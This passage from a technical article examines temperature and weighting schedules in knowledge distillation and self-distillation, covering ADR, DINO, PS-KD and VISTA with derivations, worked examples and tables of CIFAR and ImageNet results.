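Zhang and Sabuncu compared the calibration of the two approaches, again with a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. Students trained with the temperature on both networks had almost the same calibration error as their teacher, as expected from the gradients. Students trained with the temperature on the teacher alone were generally much better calibrated than the teacher, and with the best settings they were also more accurate. However, with λ = 0.6 and temperatures above 3, their calibration error was relatively large, probably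 because the targets had become too unconfident. At τ = 4 that student was accurate but badly calibrated, so the best temperature for accuracy may not be the best for calibration. The improvement also depends on the teacher being overconfident, because flattening a well-calibrated teacher's predictions would make the student underconfident.

### The argument for annealing

ADR starts with a high temperature and lowers it along half of a cosine curve. Wu and colleagues reason that the EMA teacher has learned little early in training, so a high temperature should push its predictions towards uniform noise. As the teacher becomes more accurate, a lower temperature should preserve more of what it has learned about the classes. This reasoning depends on the claims that early predictions are poor, that flattening makes their errors nearly uniform, that uniform errors do little harm, and that later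 predictions are worth preserving in more detail.

A teacher that begins as a copy of a random network makes poor predictions early in training, but the very first ones hardly need flattening. Islam, Ahad and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamic Temperature Scheduler for Knowledge Distillation* that an untrained network's logits are close to zero, so its probabilities are already nearly uniform at any ordinary temperature. Flattening matters more a little later, when the teacher is confident but still often wrong.

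In ordinary training that stage may be short. Morales-Brotons and colleagues found that averaged weights were already good after a few epochs. The cosine schedule lowers the temperature slowly at first, covering only 15% of its range in the first quarter of training. In a 200-epoch run, the temperature would stay near its maximum for far longer than the teacher needs to become useful, unless adversarial training slows the teacher a great deal.

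Flattening the teacher's predictions makes its errors nearly uniform only at high temperatures. A modest temperature reduces a mistake but leaves much of it. Suppose the teacher mistakes a cat for a dog, with logits of 2 for cat, 4 for dog and 0 for truck, and λ is 0.5. The target for dog is 0.43 at τ = 1, 0.33 at τ = 2 and 0.20 at τ = 10, compared with 0.17 under label smoothing.

On CIFAR-10, ADR lowers the temperature τ only from 2.5 to 2, which would raise the correct teacher's confidence in cat from 0.61 to 0.67. Confidence would rise by the same amount at a fixed τ of 2.5 if the teacher's logits grew by a quarter during training.

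**Uniform errors do little harm.** An error spread evenly across the classes lowers the student's confidence but does not teach it to confuse specific classes, such as cats and dogs. Label smoothing adds such errors on purpose, and mild smoothing often helps.

However, Paleka and Sanyal found in 2022 that uniform label noise damaged adversarial robustness about as much as the worst possible tampering with the training data, and that human annotators' mistakes did less damage. Wu and colleagues cite this finding against label smoothing, which is odd because their own schedule is meant to start near uniform. The finding does not transfer directly, because label noise gives some images a definite but wrong label, which the network can memorise. A flat teacher instead adds a little probability to every wrong class for every image.

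The teacher's later predictions are worth showing in more detail, but lowering the temperature does not always reveal it. Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature for this purpose. In the table above, the gap between dog and truck is largest at about τ = 2. Below that, cat has almost all the probability, and above it the three classes' probabilities become similar. If the logits were twice as large, the gap would peak at about τ = 4. A teacher that grows more confident during training may therefore need a higher temperature later on.

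This objection is weaker in adversarial training. Wu and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 spread its probability much more widely on CIFAR-10 than a normally trained one, even on unaltered images. The adversarially trained network's logits may be small enough for a falling temperature to reveal more.

### Tests of temperature schedules

Most experiments with changing temperatures use a teacher that has already finished training, so they cannot show whether annealing protects a student from the errors of a teacher that is still learning. Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, distilled ensembles of 100 image classifiers into single networks. When the student learned only the ensemble's average prediction, a fixed temperature of 2.5 worked best of the four they tried, and annealing reduced accuracy. This does not contradict the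 argument for ADR, because the ensemble was already accurate when the student began training, so annealing had no early errors to hide.

Malinin and colleagues did need annealing for a harder task, in which the student also learned how much the ensemble's members disagreed. Training made poor progress at first because the trained members put nearly all their probability on one class, while the untrained student's distribution over predictions was centered near uniform. Raising the temperature of both brought them closer together, and lowering it to 1 during training restored the ensemble's original predictions. A starting temperature of 10 worked well, and training needed at least 5. On CIFAR-100 the student's error was 27.9%, about the same as the 28.0% from plain distillation at a fixed temperature.

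Islam and colleagues lowered a temperature shared by both networks, usually from 8 to 4 for teachers and students of similar design on CIFAR-100. Their schedule was also designed to respond to the gap between the two networks' losses. The schedule improved plain distillation by 0.11 to 0.75 percentage points in five of six such pairs, and by 2.38 points in the sixth. There, distillation at a fixed temperature scored 70.33%, no better than the 70.36% of a student trained without a teacher, so the large gain may be due more to a poor baseline than to the schedule. Adding the schedule to two newer distillation methods improved them by 0.01 to 0.55 points on the same pairs.

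Their explanation for the gains is also doubtful. They argue that low temperatures early in training make the gradients too large and that high temperatures later make them vanish. That would be true without the τ² factor, but their loss includes it, so the gradient at high temperature approaches 1/K times the difference between the logits instead of vanishing.

Frank and Davis found little reason to vary the temperature. In early experiments, temperatures that changed during training or differed between teacher and student gave no significant improvement over a fixed, shared one. None of seven newer distillation methods, including one that learns a temperature schedule, consistently beat the original approach. With SGD, the standard form of gradient descent, low temperatures did better in short runs and high temperatures in long ones. Each of these runs used a fixed temperature, so they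 don't directly test a schedule, but they give no support to starting high and ending low.

Other work changes the temperature for different reasons. *Soft Label Pruning and Quantization for Large-Scale Dataset Distillation* (2026) studies methods that replace a large training set with a small synthetic one and stored teacher predictions. Lowering the temperature gives the student several versions of the same stored logits, which partly makes up for storing fewer. *Being Strong Progressively!* (2025) describes a method for language models that raises the temperature from 1 to 2 while adding harder examples, so the student learns first from the teacher's most confident predictions and later from softer ones.

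The closest thing to a direct test remains the ablation by Wu and colleagues, in which annealing both τ and λ improved robustness.

### Teachers that sharpen

Some methods use an EMA teacher whose predictions are sharper than the student's. The best-known is DINO, which Caron, Touvron and colleagues introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021). DINO trains an image network without labels. The student receives one crop of an image and learns to match the teacher's output for another crop. Each output is a probability distribution over 65,536 categories with no predefined meaning.

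The student's temperature is fixed at 0.1. The teacher's starts at 0.04 and rises steadily to 0.07 over the first 30 epochs. These numbers are not comparable with those of an ordinary classifier, because DINO normalises the vectors that go into its last layer, which keeps the logits small. The ratio between the two temperatures is more informative. If the student's temperature is τₛ and the teacher's is τₜ, the gradient is zero when

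student's logits = teacher's logits × τₛ/τₜ

apart from a constant. In ADR at τ = 2, the ratio is 1/2, so the student's logits move towards half the teacher's. In DINO the ratio falls from 2.5 to about 1.4, so the student learns to be more confident than its teacher throughout.

DINO sharpens the teacher's predictions with a low temperature because it has no labels to keep them informative. The student and teacher could agree perfectly by giving every image the same output, either uniform or with all the probability on one category. This failure is known as collapse. Centring, which subtracts a running average from the teacher's logits, prevents a single category from dominating but pushes the output towards uniform. Sharpening has the opposite effect. In Caron and colleagues' experiments, the output collapsed to a single category without centring and to uniform without sharpening.

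The rising schedule also guards against collapse. With a fixed teacher temperature above 0.06, the training loss settled at ln K, the value for a uniform output. Caron and colleagues avoided this at higher temperatures by starting lower and raising the temperature during the first epochs. DINO raises the temperature while ADR lowers it because a flat teacher early in training leaves DINO's student with nothing to learn, whereas ADR's student can still learn from the label.

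Semi-supervised methods often sharpen the teacher's predictions on unlabelled images because those predictions are the only targets available. *Visual Prompt Tuning for Test-time Domain Adaptation* (2022) also uses sharpening to adapt a trained classifier to a new kind of image without labels. Its method trains the student partly on the teacher's class predictions and partly with a version of DINO's loss, which includes sharpening and centring to avoid collapse.

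Sharpening increases the teacher's confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones. The teacher that mistook the cat for a dog gives dog a probability of 0.87 at τ = 1 and 0.98 at τ = 0.5. If the image has no label, the target would not correct this mistake, and training on that target would add to the student's confirmation bias.

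## Mixing the teacher's prediction with the label

Including the label in the target limits the harm from a mistaken teacher only if the label has enough weight. On CIFAR-10, ADR gives the teacher up to 95% of the target, and at that weight even a slightly mistaken teacher would make the target favor the wrong class. Wu and colleagues therefore lower the teacher's weight, λ, separately for each image the teacher gets wrong.

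### The recipe

For every batch, ADR does the following:

1. Take the current τ and λ from their schedules, which depend only on how far training has got.
2. Run the unaltered images through the teacher, divide its logits by τ and apply softmax. This gives the softened prediction t.
3. For each image, find the gap Δ between the probability of the teacher's top class and the probability of the labelled class. If these are the same class, Δ is zero.
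4. Subtract the gap to get the image's own trust weight, λᵢ = λ − Δ, and raise it to zero if it is negative.
5. Mix the target, q = λᵢ × t + (1 − λᵢ) × label.
6. Attack the image. Starting from a random point near the original, change every pixel by 2/255 of its range in the direction that raises the student's cross-entropy with q, and repeat this ten times without moving any pixel more than 8/255 from its original value.
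7. Train the student on the attacked image with the same q, then move the teacher a small step towards the student.

The teacher and student see different versions of the image. Wu and colleagues found that robust networks give similar outputs for an image before and after an attack, so they use the same soft target, q, for the image and every version of it within the attacker's reach. The attack also uses q, so it looks for the version on which the student's prediction is furthest from q, which may not be the one on which it is furthest from the label. Ordinary adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes 11 forward and 11 backward passes per batch. ADR adds one forward pass for the teacher.

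Mixing a label with a network's own prediction is an older idea. *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* (2014) describes a "soft" version that uses the student's current probabilities and a "hard" version that uses only its top class. In the hard version, the labeled class has the highest probability in the mixed target whenever the label's weight is above one half. In the soft version, the weight needed depends on how much more probability the student gives to another class than to the labeled one.

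### Why the labelled class stays on top

Suppose the teacher prefers a wrong class. The target gives that class λᵢ × t(wrong), and it gives the labelled class λᵢ × t(label) + 1 − λᵢ. The label's lead is therefore

1 − λᵢ − λᵢ × Δ = 1 − λᵢ(1 + Δ)

This is positive when λᵢ is below 1/(1 + Δ). Englesson and Azizpour (2019), in *Efficient Evaluation-Time Uncertainty Estimation by Improved Distillation*, derived the same condition for distilling an ensemble, as a lower bound of Δ/(1 + Δ) on the label's weight. Since Δ is at most 1, any λ below one half meets the condition without a correction.

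ADR's rule always satisfies the condition. Because λ is at most 1,

(λ − Δ)(1 + Δ) ≤ (1 − Δ)(1 + Δ) = 1 − Δ² ≤ 1

and when the rule raises a negative λᵢ to zero, the target is simply the hard label. Every other wrong class has a lower probability than the teacher's top class, so none of them can overtake the label either. The label's lead works out at (1 − λ)(1 + Δ) + Δ², which is above zero whenever λ is below 1. If the teacher already ranks the labelled class first, mixing in the label only increases its lead.

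Suppose the teacher gives a photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.2 for cat, 0.6 for dog and 0.2 for truck, and λ is 0.9. Without the correction, the target would be 0.28 for cat, 0.54 for dog and 0.18 for truck, and the student would learn to call the cat a dog. The gap between the teacher's probabilities for dog and cat is 0.4, so ADR lowers λᵢ to 0.5, and the target becomes 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for truck.

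The correction is larger than it needs to be. In this example any λᵢ below 0.714 would have kept cat on top. At λ = 0.95, the highest value Wu and colleagues use, the figures for different gaps are:

| Gap Δ | Largest safe λᵢ | ADR's λᵢ | Label's lead in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.055 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.73 |

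The more confident the teacher is in its mistake, the closer the target comes to a hard label. This is a little awkward for a method meant to avoid hard labels, since the images that the teacher gets badly wrong are often ambiguous or unusual. Softening reduces the problem, because in ADR the gap is computed after the logits are divided by τ. A teacher with logits of 2 for cat, 4 for dog and 0 for truck has a gap of 0.75 at τ = 1 but only 0.42 at τ = 2.

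Englesson and Azizpour preferred to stay near the smallest correction, which makes the label just as probable as the teacher's choice and leaves as much probability as possible on the wrong classes. They argued that a target should be no more wrong than a uniform distribution, but that a uniform target would discard what the teacher knows about the other classes. In their tests, the correction helped slightly on CIFAR-100 but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where they suspected that their ensembles misclassified too few images for it to matter. The correction probably matters more in ADR, because an EMA teacher that starts from random weights makes far more mistakes, at least early on. Wu and colleagues' ablations vary τ and λ but do not isolate the correction's effect.

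### The price of protecting the label

The rule preserves labelling errors. Suppose the photograph in the example shows a dog that somebody labelled "cat". The teacher is then right to favour dog, at 0.6, but the target still puts 0.6 on cat. If the teacher became surer of dog, the target would favour cat more strongly, and once the gap reached λ the student would train on the wrong label alone. Other methods let a confident teacher override the label, but they risk training the student on the teacher's mistakes.

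Lowering λᵢ also shrinks all the wrong classes by the same factor. In the example, dog has three times truck's probability before and after the correction, although confusing a cat with a dog is much more reasonable than confusing it with a truck. *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) proposes correcting the teacher class by class. Its target may put only a limited amount of probability on classes that clearly do not fit the image, must put at least a certain amount on classes related to the right one, and must be neither too sharp nor too flat. This requires knowing which classes are related, for instance from a taxonomy or a classifier's confusions, whereas ADR needs only the label.

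### How much of the label's pull remains

Once the target is fixed, the gradient on the student's logits is p − q, which rearranges to

(p − label) − λᵢ × (t − label)

The first part is the gradient of ordinary training. The second is the teacher's error against the label, and it cancels some of the first. *Knowledge Distillation Performs Partial Variance Reduction* (Safaryan, Peste and Alistarh, 2023) shows that for linear models, the gradient on the weights is likewise the student's gradient minus λ times the teacher's. For deep networks, this relation is only approximate. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the approximate gradient pointed in much the same direction as the true one, but the match worsened as λ grew.

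A teacher that fits the labels perfectly therefore has no effect on the student's gradient, because its error is zero. But with softening at τ = 2, even a teacher that correctly predicts "cat" with fair confidence has a large error against the label, and this error keeps cancelling part of the student's gradient.

Kim and colleagues worked out how the cancellation differs between images when τ is 1 and the teacher is the student from one epoch earlier. Add up the sizes of the gradients over all classes. Provided that the student is at least as accurate as its teacher on the image and λ is not too large, distillation multiplies this sum by

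1 − λ × (teacher's probability of being wrong / student's probability of being wrong)

With λ = 0.5, the factor is 0.25 on an image where the student has cut its probability of being wrong from 0.3 to 0.2, and 0.5 on an image where that probability is stuck at 0.6. Hard images therefore keep a larger share of their gradient than images the student is learning quickly.

When the teacher has caught up completely, the factor is 1 − λ for every image, as with a live teacher. At λ = 0.95, the gradient is a twentieth of what the label alone would give. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, keeps its full strength. For plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to dividing the learning rate by 20 and multiplying weight decay by 20, so a high λ regularises the network even when the teacher adds no new information.

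### Where training would settle

To see where the loop between a less confident student and a less confident teacher ends, suppose that the student fits its target exactly and that the teacher has caught up with it. Both then have the same logits z on a given image, and the student's prediction p must satisfy

p = λ × softmax(z/τ) + (1 − λ) × label, with p = softmax(z)

The teacher no longer corrects the label, because a student that fits its target ranks the labelled class first, and so does the teacher built from the student's weights.

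At τ = 1 the teacher's prediction is p itself, so the equation reduces to (1 − λ) × p = (1 − λ) × label. For any λ below 1 the only solution is the hard label, so the softness is temporary. If we treat training as a series of rounds in which the student fits its target and the teacher then copies the student, each round multiplies the probability of every wrong class by λ. The total probability on wrong classes halves in about two rounds at λ = 0.7 and in about 14 at λ = 0.95.

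**At τ above 1** the softness lasts. Any two wrong classes i and j get their probability only from the teacher, so

p(i)/p(j) = t(i)/t(j) = (p(i)/p(j))^(1/τ)

Each round replaces the ratio between two wrong classes' probabilities with its τ-th root, so the ratio settles at 1, the only ratio that equals its own root. If dog starts out 16 times as likely as truck and τ is 2, the ratio falls to 4 after one round, then 2, then 1.4. Once the ratios settle, all the wrong classes have the same probability and the target is ordinary label smoothing. The teacher was supposed to improve on label smoothing by ranking the wrong classes, but under these assumptions the repeated rounds erase that ranking.

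With ten classes and the wrong ones equally likely, the true class has a probability of 0.44 when λ = 0.7 and τ = 2.5, the values at the start of ADR's schedule on CIFAR-10. Softening lowers the teacher's probability for the true class to 0.195, and mixing in the label brings it back to 0.7 × 0.195 + 0.3 ≈ 0.44. At the end of the schedule, when λ = 0.95 and τ = 2, the true class has 0.18 and each wrong class has 0.09. These targets are equivalent to label smoothing with ε of about 0.63 at the start and 0.91 at the end, compared with the usual 0.1.

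When τ is above 1, the hard label still solves the equation, but only with infinite logits, and a student close to the hard label moves away from it. With λ = 0.95 and τ = 2, a student that gives the true class a probability of 0.9999 would give it 0.97 after one round, 0.68 after two and 0.36 after three.

The same calculation for the settings Wu and colleagues used on each dataset gives:

| Dataset | Classes | Start (λ, τ) | True class settles at | End (λ, τ) | True class settles at |
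|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.7, 2.5 | 0.44 | 0.95, 2 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.7, 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.95, 1 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 0.5, 2 | 0.54 | 0.9, 1.5 | 0.14 |

On CIFAR-10, the rise in λ accounts for nearly all of the effect. If τ stayed at 2.5 throughout instead of being annealed, the final value would be 0.17 rather than 0.18.

The temperature matters much more on CIFAR-100 because it ends at exactly 1. With λ = 0.95, the probability of the true class settles at 0.20 when τ is 1.1, at 0.84 when τ is 1.01, and at 1 when τ is 1. The last part of the CIFAR-100 run therefore pushes the student back towards hard labels, while the CIFAR-10 run never does. A difference of 0.1 in τ is easy to overlook when tuning, but near 1 it can reverse the recipe's long-run effect.

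These numbers are an idealisation, not measurements of trained networks. The equation leaves out several things:

- The teacher sees the unaltered image and the student sees the attacked one. The teacher is therefore usually surer of the true class than the student, which makes the target firmer than the equation assumes.
- A real student has limited capacity and cannot fit every target. It also uses the same weights for all images, so a cat that looks like a dog will probably keep some extra probability on dog. This is the main reason to expect that the teacher's ranking survives in practice.
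- λ and τ keep changing, and weight decay pulls the logits towards zero.

How well the student can fit its targets probably limits the loop more than the teacher's speed does. At γ = 0.995 the teacher's memory is half an epoch, so it can catch up with the student hundreds of times in a 200-epoch run.

Wu and colleagues found that a network trained with ADR on CIFAR-10 spread its probability more widely than one trained with hard labels, on both clean and attacked images. This agrees with the direction of the calculation. However, any soft target would have a similar effect, so the result does not show that the feedback loop contributed.

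### What happens without the label

With λ at 1, a student that fits its target exactly ends up with the teacher's logits divided by τ, apart from a constant added to all of them. After n rounds the differences between logits have shrunk by a factor of τⁿ. A cat photograph with logits of 4, 2 and 0 would go through these predictions at τ = 2:

| Rounds | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
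| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

A temperature above 1 drives predictions towards uniform, whatever the image shows. With an EMA teacher this happens gradually. If averaging the weights also averages the logits, which is roughly true when the student changes slowly, each step shrinks the teacher's logits by a fraction (1 − γ)(1 − 1/τ). At γ = 0.995 and τ = 2, they shrink by a factor of 2.7 every 400 steps, or about once an epoch on CIFAR-10. A temperature below 1 drives each prediction towards a single class, and a temperature of exactly 1 leaves predictions unchanged.

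Even a small weight on the label prevents this. Once the teacher ranks the labelled class first, it gives that class a probability of at least 1/K, so the target gives it at least 1 − λ + λ/K. For ten classes and λ = 0.95, that is 0.145, while the other classes average at most 0.095. The margin is narrow, but the target always favours the labelled class.

Applying the temperature to both networks avoids this kind of decay. *Rethinking Self-Distillation* (2024) proves a version of this for a linear classifier on fixed features, trained in repeated rounds on its own predictions with a penalty on large weights. The softened predictions are the same at every temperature. However, the penalty itself causes a collapse. The weights in this model are built from the differences between successive rounds' predictions, so if the predictions stop changing, the weights must be zero and the output uniform.

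*Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (2020) reaches a similar result for regression, where the target is a number. Each round multiplies every component of the prediction by a factor below 1, and shrinks the weaker components faster. At first this simplifies the solution, which can be useful. But if the zero function comes to fit the shrinking targets within the allowed error, the solution jumps to zero and stays there. Regularisation without fresh labels is therefore enough to make repeated self-distillation lose its signal, even without a high temperature.

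#### Collapse in label-free training

In label-free methods such as DINO, the cross-entropy loss splits into two parts:

loss = entropy of the teacher's output + divergence between teacher and student

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. *Panda* (2025), which trains a network on data from particle detectors, uses this split to explain why collapse is permanent. If the teacher and student give the same output for every input, the divergence is zero, and since no gradient flows through the teacher, the student receives no gradient. The entropy shows which collapse has happened, since it is ln K if the output is uniform and zero if a single category has all the probability.

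Besides sharpening and centring, DINO needs its teacher to lag behind the student. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* compares four teachers by the ImageNet accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier on the resulting features. A copy of the current student and the student from the previous step both scored 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. The student from the previous epoch reached 66.6%, and the EMA teacher reached 72.8%.

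The teacher does not strictly have to lag behind the student, however. With a stronger normalisation across each batch in place of centring, training no longer collapsed when the teacher was a copy of the current student. A linear classifier trained on the resulting features reached 72.2% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the EMA teacher with centring. The running average used for centring also has to follow changes in the teacher quickly enough, and training collapsed when its decay was 0.999.

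Training is still sensitive to these settings, and a run can fail without showing either of the usual symptoms. *dIon* (2026) describes early runs of a similar method on mass spectra, which are measurements of the fragments of molecules. In one run, the teacher's temperature rose from 0.03 to 0.09 over 30 epochs, and its decay rose from 0.996 to 0.9995. The teacher and student converged on the same output distribution for every spectrum. That distribution was neither uniform nor concentrated on a single category, so its entropy looked normal. The collapse was visible only in the divergence and the variation between outputs in a batch, which were both near zero. In another run, the temperature ended at 0.07 and the decay started at 0.997. The teacher became too sharp, and its entropy dropped almost to zero for several epochs before partly recovering.

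## Schedules that raise the teacher's weight during training

In most self-distillation methods, the teacher's weight λ rises during training, so that the student relies more on the labels while the teacher is still poor and more on the teacher once it has improved. Some methods start λ at zero and others at 0.7, and the best final value ranges from 0.3 to 1. Few experiments test whether the rise itself helps, and most that do compare schedules that also differ in other ways.

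### The formulas

Write u for the share of training completed, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Kim and colleagues call their method progressive self-knowledge distillation, or PS-KD, and raise λ in a straight line from zero:

λ(u) = λ_end × u

On CIFAR-100 their final value is 0.8. Corn and Weinshall use a curve in VISTA that rises quickly and then levels off:

λ(u) = (1 − exp(−2u)) / (1 − exp(−2))

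It runs from 0 to 1, so in the last epoch the label has no direct influence at all. They chose the shape to mirror the way training error usually falls, fast and then slowly. ADR follows half a cosine:

λ(u) = λ_start + (λ_end − λ_start) × (1 − cos(πu))/2

Wu and colleagues set the range to 0.7–0.95 on both CIFAR datasets and 0.5–0.9 on Tiny ImageNet. The temperature falls by 0.5 along the same curve.

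| Schedule | Start | 25% | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS-KD, CIFAR-100 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| VISTA | 0 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| ADR, CIFAR | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| ADR, Tiny ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| ADR's temperature, CIFAR-10 | 2.50 | 2.43 | 2.25 | 2.07 | 2.00 |

PS-KD begins as ordinary training on labels, while ADR gives the teacher 70% of the target from the first step (λ = 0.7). ADR can start this high because the early teacher's predictions are nearly uniform, so a high λ makes the labels very soft without relying on anything the teacher has learned about the image. On CIFAR-10, the first targets put about 0.37 on the labelled class and 0.07 on each of the others, which is label smoothing with an ε of 0.7.

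PS-KD leaves the temperature at 1 and never adjusts λ for individual images, so a low early weight is its only protection against a bad teacher. ADR uses a high temperature and a correction for images that the teacher gets wrong. The drawback is that ADR's student never trains on confident targets, except for images where the correction removes the teacher altogether.

ADR's schedule also changes the targets less than one might expect from the table. Suppose the teacher's logits for the cat photograph stayed at 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck throughout training. The difference between the target probabilities for dog and truck would grow from 0.105 to 0.147 under ADR's CIFAR-10 schedule, and from 0 to 0.081 under PS-KD's. Most of the detail that ADR's targets gain must therefore come from growth in the teacher's logits.

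Other methods train on labels alone for a while and then add the teacher. Hahn and Choi (2019), in *Self-Knowledge Distillation in Natural Language Processing*, trained a language model on labels for 500 batches, then raised the teacher's weight by 0.0002 per batch, which takes another 5,000 batches to reach 1. On a larger dataset they waited 900 batches and raised it by 0.00011 per batch. When the network predicts the wrong word, their soft target splits the probability between the right word and the predicted one, according to how close the two are in the network's own word vectors. The wrong word never gets more than half, so even at a weight of 1 the network is never trained to give it a higher probability than the right word.

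*What Do Students Learn?* (Kang and Kim, 2026) switches abruptly from training on labels alone to training on a mixture of labels and teacher predictions with a constant weight. Self-adaptive training also introduces the model's predictions late. Mean Teacher's ramp-up is an earlier schedule related to all of these.

### The argument behind PS-KD's schedule

Kim and colleagues use the previous epoch's network as the teacher. They either keep it in memory and run it alongside the current network, or save its predictions to disk during that epoch. Saving the predictions uses no extra GPU memory, but it is nearly impossible for machine translation, because it would mean storing a distribution over the whole vocabulary for every word in a large body of text.

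They give two reasons for starting low. The first is that an early teacher is unreliable. The second comes from the factor by which distillation rescales an image's gradient, 1 − λ × (previous probability of being wrong / current probability of being wrong). This formula holds only while training still pushes every wrong class down. The gradient on a wrong class i is its current probability minus λ times its previous one, so the condition is

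λ ≤ current p(i) / previous p(i), for every wrong class i

Early in training the network improves fast, so this limit is low. Suppose that in one epoch the probability of dog for an easy cat photograph falls from 0.40 to 0.10, and that of truck from 0.20 to 0.05. The limit on λ is then 0.25, the ratio of the new probabilities to the old. At λ = 0.8 the target for dog would be 0.32, and training would undo most of the epoch's progress. Later the probabilities barely change from one epoch to the next, so the limit approaches 1 and a large λ is safe.

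The same formula gives a reason for λ to keep rising. The table shows the share of the gradient that remains for four invented images:

| Stage | Image | Probability of being wrong | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Easy | 0.60 → 0.15 | 0.20 | condition fails |
| Early | Hard | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Late | Easy | 0.020 → 0.018 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Late | Hard | 0.50 → 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.18 |

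At λ = 0.2, the hard image keeps about four times as large a share as the easy one early in training, but the two shares are almost equal late in training. Raising λ to 0.8 restores some of the difference. Kim and colleagues conclude that λ should start small and grow, so that training keeps favouring hard images.

They checked this on 100 CIFAR-100 images that the network classified correctly in fewer than 50 of 300 epochs. The PS-KD network was less overconfident on them than networks trained with other methods. That fits the argument, although soft targets also reduce overconfidence for simpler reasons. Hard images may not deserve the emphasis, because a mislabelled image looks just like a hard one.

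The derivation does not justify ADR's rising λ, because ADR's softened targets can push up the scores of wrong classes even when student and teacher are identical.

### What PS-KD's experiments found

Kim and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs, three runs each. They tuned λ_end on a ResNet-18 and used the resulting value, 0.8, for all five. Test errors in per cent were:

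| Network | Labels only | Label smoothing | PS-KD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 24.18 | 20.94 | 20.82 |
| ResNet-101 | 20.75 | 19.84 | 19.43 |
| DenseNet-121 | 20.05 | 19.80 | 18.73 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 18.65 | 17.60 | 17.28 |
| PyramidNet | 16.80 | 17.82 | 15.49 |

PS-KD had the best accuracy in every comparison, but on ResNet-18 plain label smoothing gave nearly all of the gain. The methods differed more in calibration on that network, where the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 11.84 percentage points with labels only, 10.79 with label smoothing and 1.77 with PS-KD. On ResNeXt-29, PS-KD made calibration worse, widening the gap from 4.17 to 9.15 points, and a λ_end of 0.7 would have given that network better accuracy and calibration.

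Kang and Kim got less favorable results when they replicated PS-KD as a rival to their own method. It raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 75.86% to 77.41% and DenseNet-121's from 79.03% to 79.84%, but ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 did slightly worse than with labels alone. PS-KD also trained for 300 epochs in these runs, and the baseline for only 200. Researchers tend to tune rival methods less carefully than their own, so PS-KD's true benefit may lie between the two sets of results.

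#### Fixed against growing

To separate the effect of the schedule from that of the teacher, Kim and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100 with λ either fixed at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 or growing linearly to 0.8. Even a fixed λ of 0.1 beat label smoothing with an ε of 0.1, so the teacher's predictions were more useful than uniform ones. Results improved as the fixed value rose, and linear growth to 0.8 gave the lowest error and test loss.

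Kim and colleagues' comparison is the cleaner of the two available tests of a rising λ, because the growing schedule ends at 0.8, the same value as the best constant. The growing schedule did better, but the test covers one network on one dataset with clean labels, and they present the results as training curves, which makes the size of the advantage hard to judge. The test also suggests that trusting the teacher early does less harm than their gradient argument implies, since 0.8 was the best constant despite being far above the limit that argument sets for early training. With a fifth of its target still coming from correct labels, the student evidently recovers from a bad start.

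#### ImageNet

The best final weight was much lower on ImageNet. Kim and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 for 90 epochs with five values of λ_end drawn at random:

| λ_end | Error (%) | Gap between confidence and accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 21.95 | 5.08 |
| 0.1 | 21.89 | 2.96 |
| 0.3 | 21.51 | 1.85 |
| 0.5 | 21.67 | 7.33 |
| 0.8 | 22.40 | 13.65 |
| 0.9 | 22.69 | 17.1 |

On ImageNet, the λ_end that worked on CIFAR-100 did worse than no distillation. The best setting gained 0.44 points over labels alone and the worst lost 0.74, so the possible loss from a poor choice is larger than the possible gain. Kim and colleagues describe the method as fairly robust to λ_end. It was more robust than one rival, but that is weak evidence because the rival's error ranged from 21.67% to 23.28% over its own five settings.

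One possible cause, based on the gradient argument, is that last epoch's network is much further behind the current one on ImageNet, where an epoch has 1.2 million images, than on CIFAR-100, where it has 50,000. Kim and colleagues expect that a teacher half an epoch old would do better. Another possible cause, based on the calibration figures, is that the ImageNet network was less overconfident to begin with, so soft targets had less to correct. At 0.8 the student had probably become underconfident. Similarly, calibration on CIFAR-100 got worse above 0.8 while accuracy was still improving.

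An EMA teacher with a short memory avoids the first problem but not the second. PS-KD also beat label smoothing on translation between English and German, where Kim and colleagues chose a λ_end of 0.7. From English to German, it scored 30.0 against 29.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

### VISTA

Corn and Weinshall address a different problem, which is that a network learns to classify some images correctly during training and later gets them wrong, even as its overall accuracy rises. For each epoch, they measured the share of validation images that the network got right then but wrong at the end of training. This share averaged 10.60% in ordinary training and 2.97% with VISTA.

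VISTA's teacher combines the predictions of saved versions of the network, one from each past epoch. After every epoch, the method:

1. Ranks all saved versions by accuracy on a held-out validation set.
2. Credits the best version with every validation image it classifies correctly.
3. Goes down the ranking and credits each version only with the correct images that no better version got right.
4. Turns the credits into weights that add up to 1, and averages the versions' predictions with those weights.
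5. Mixes this average with the label, using the scheduled λ.

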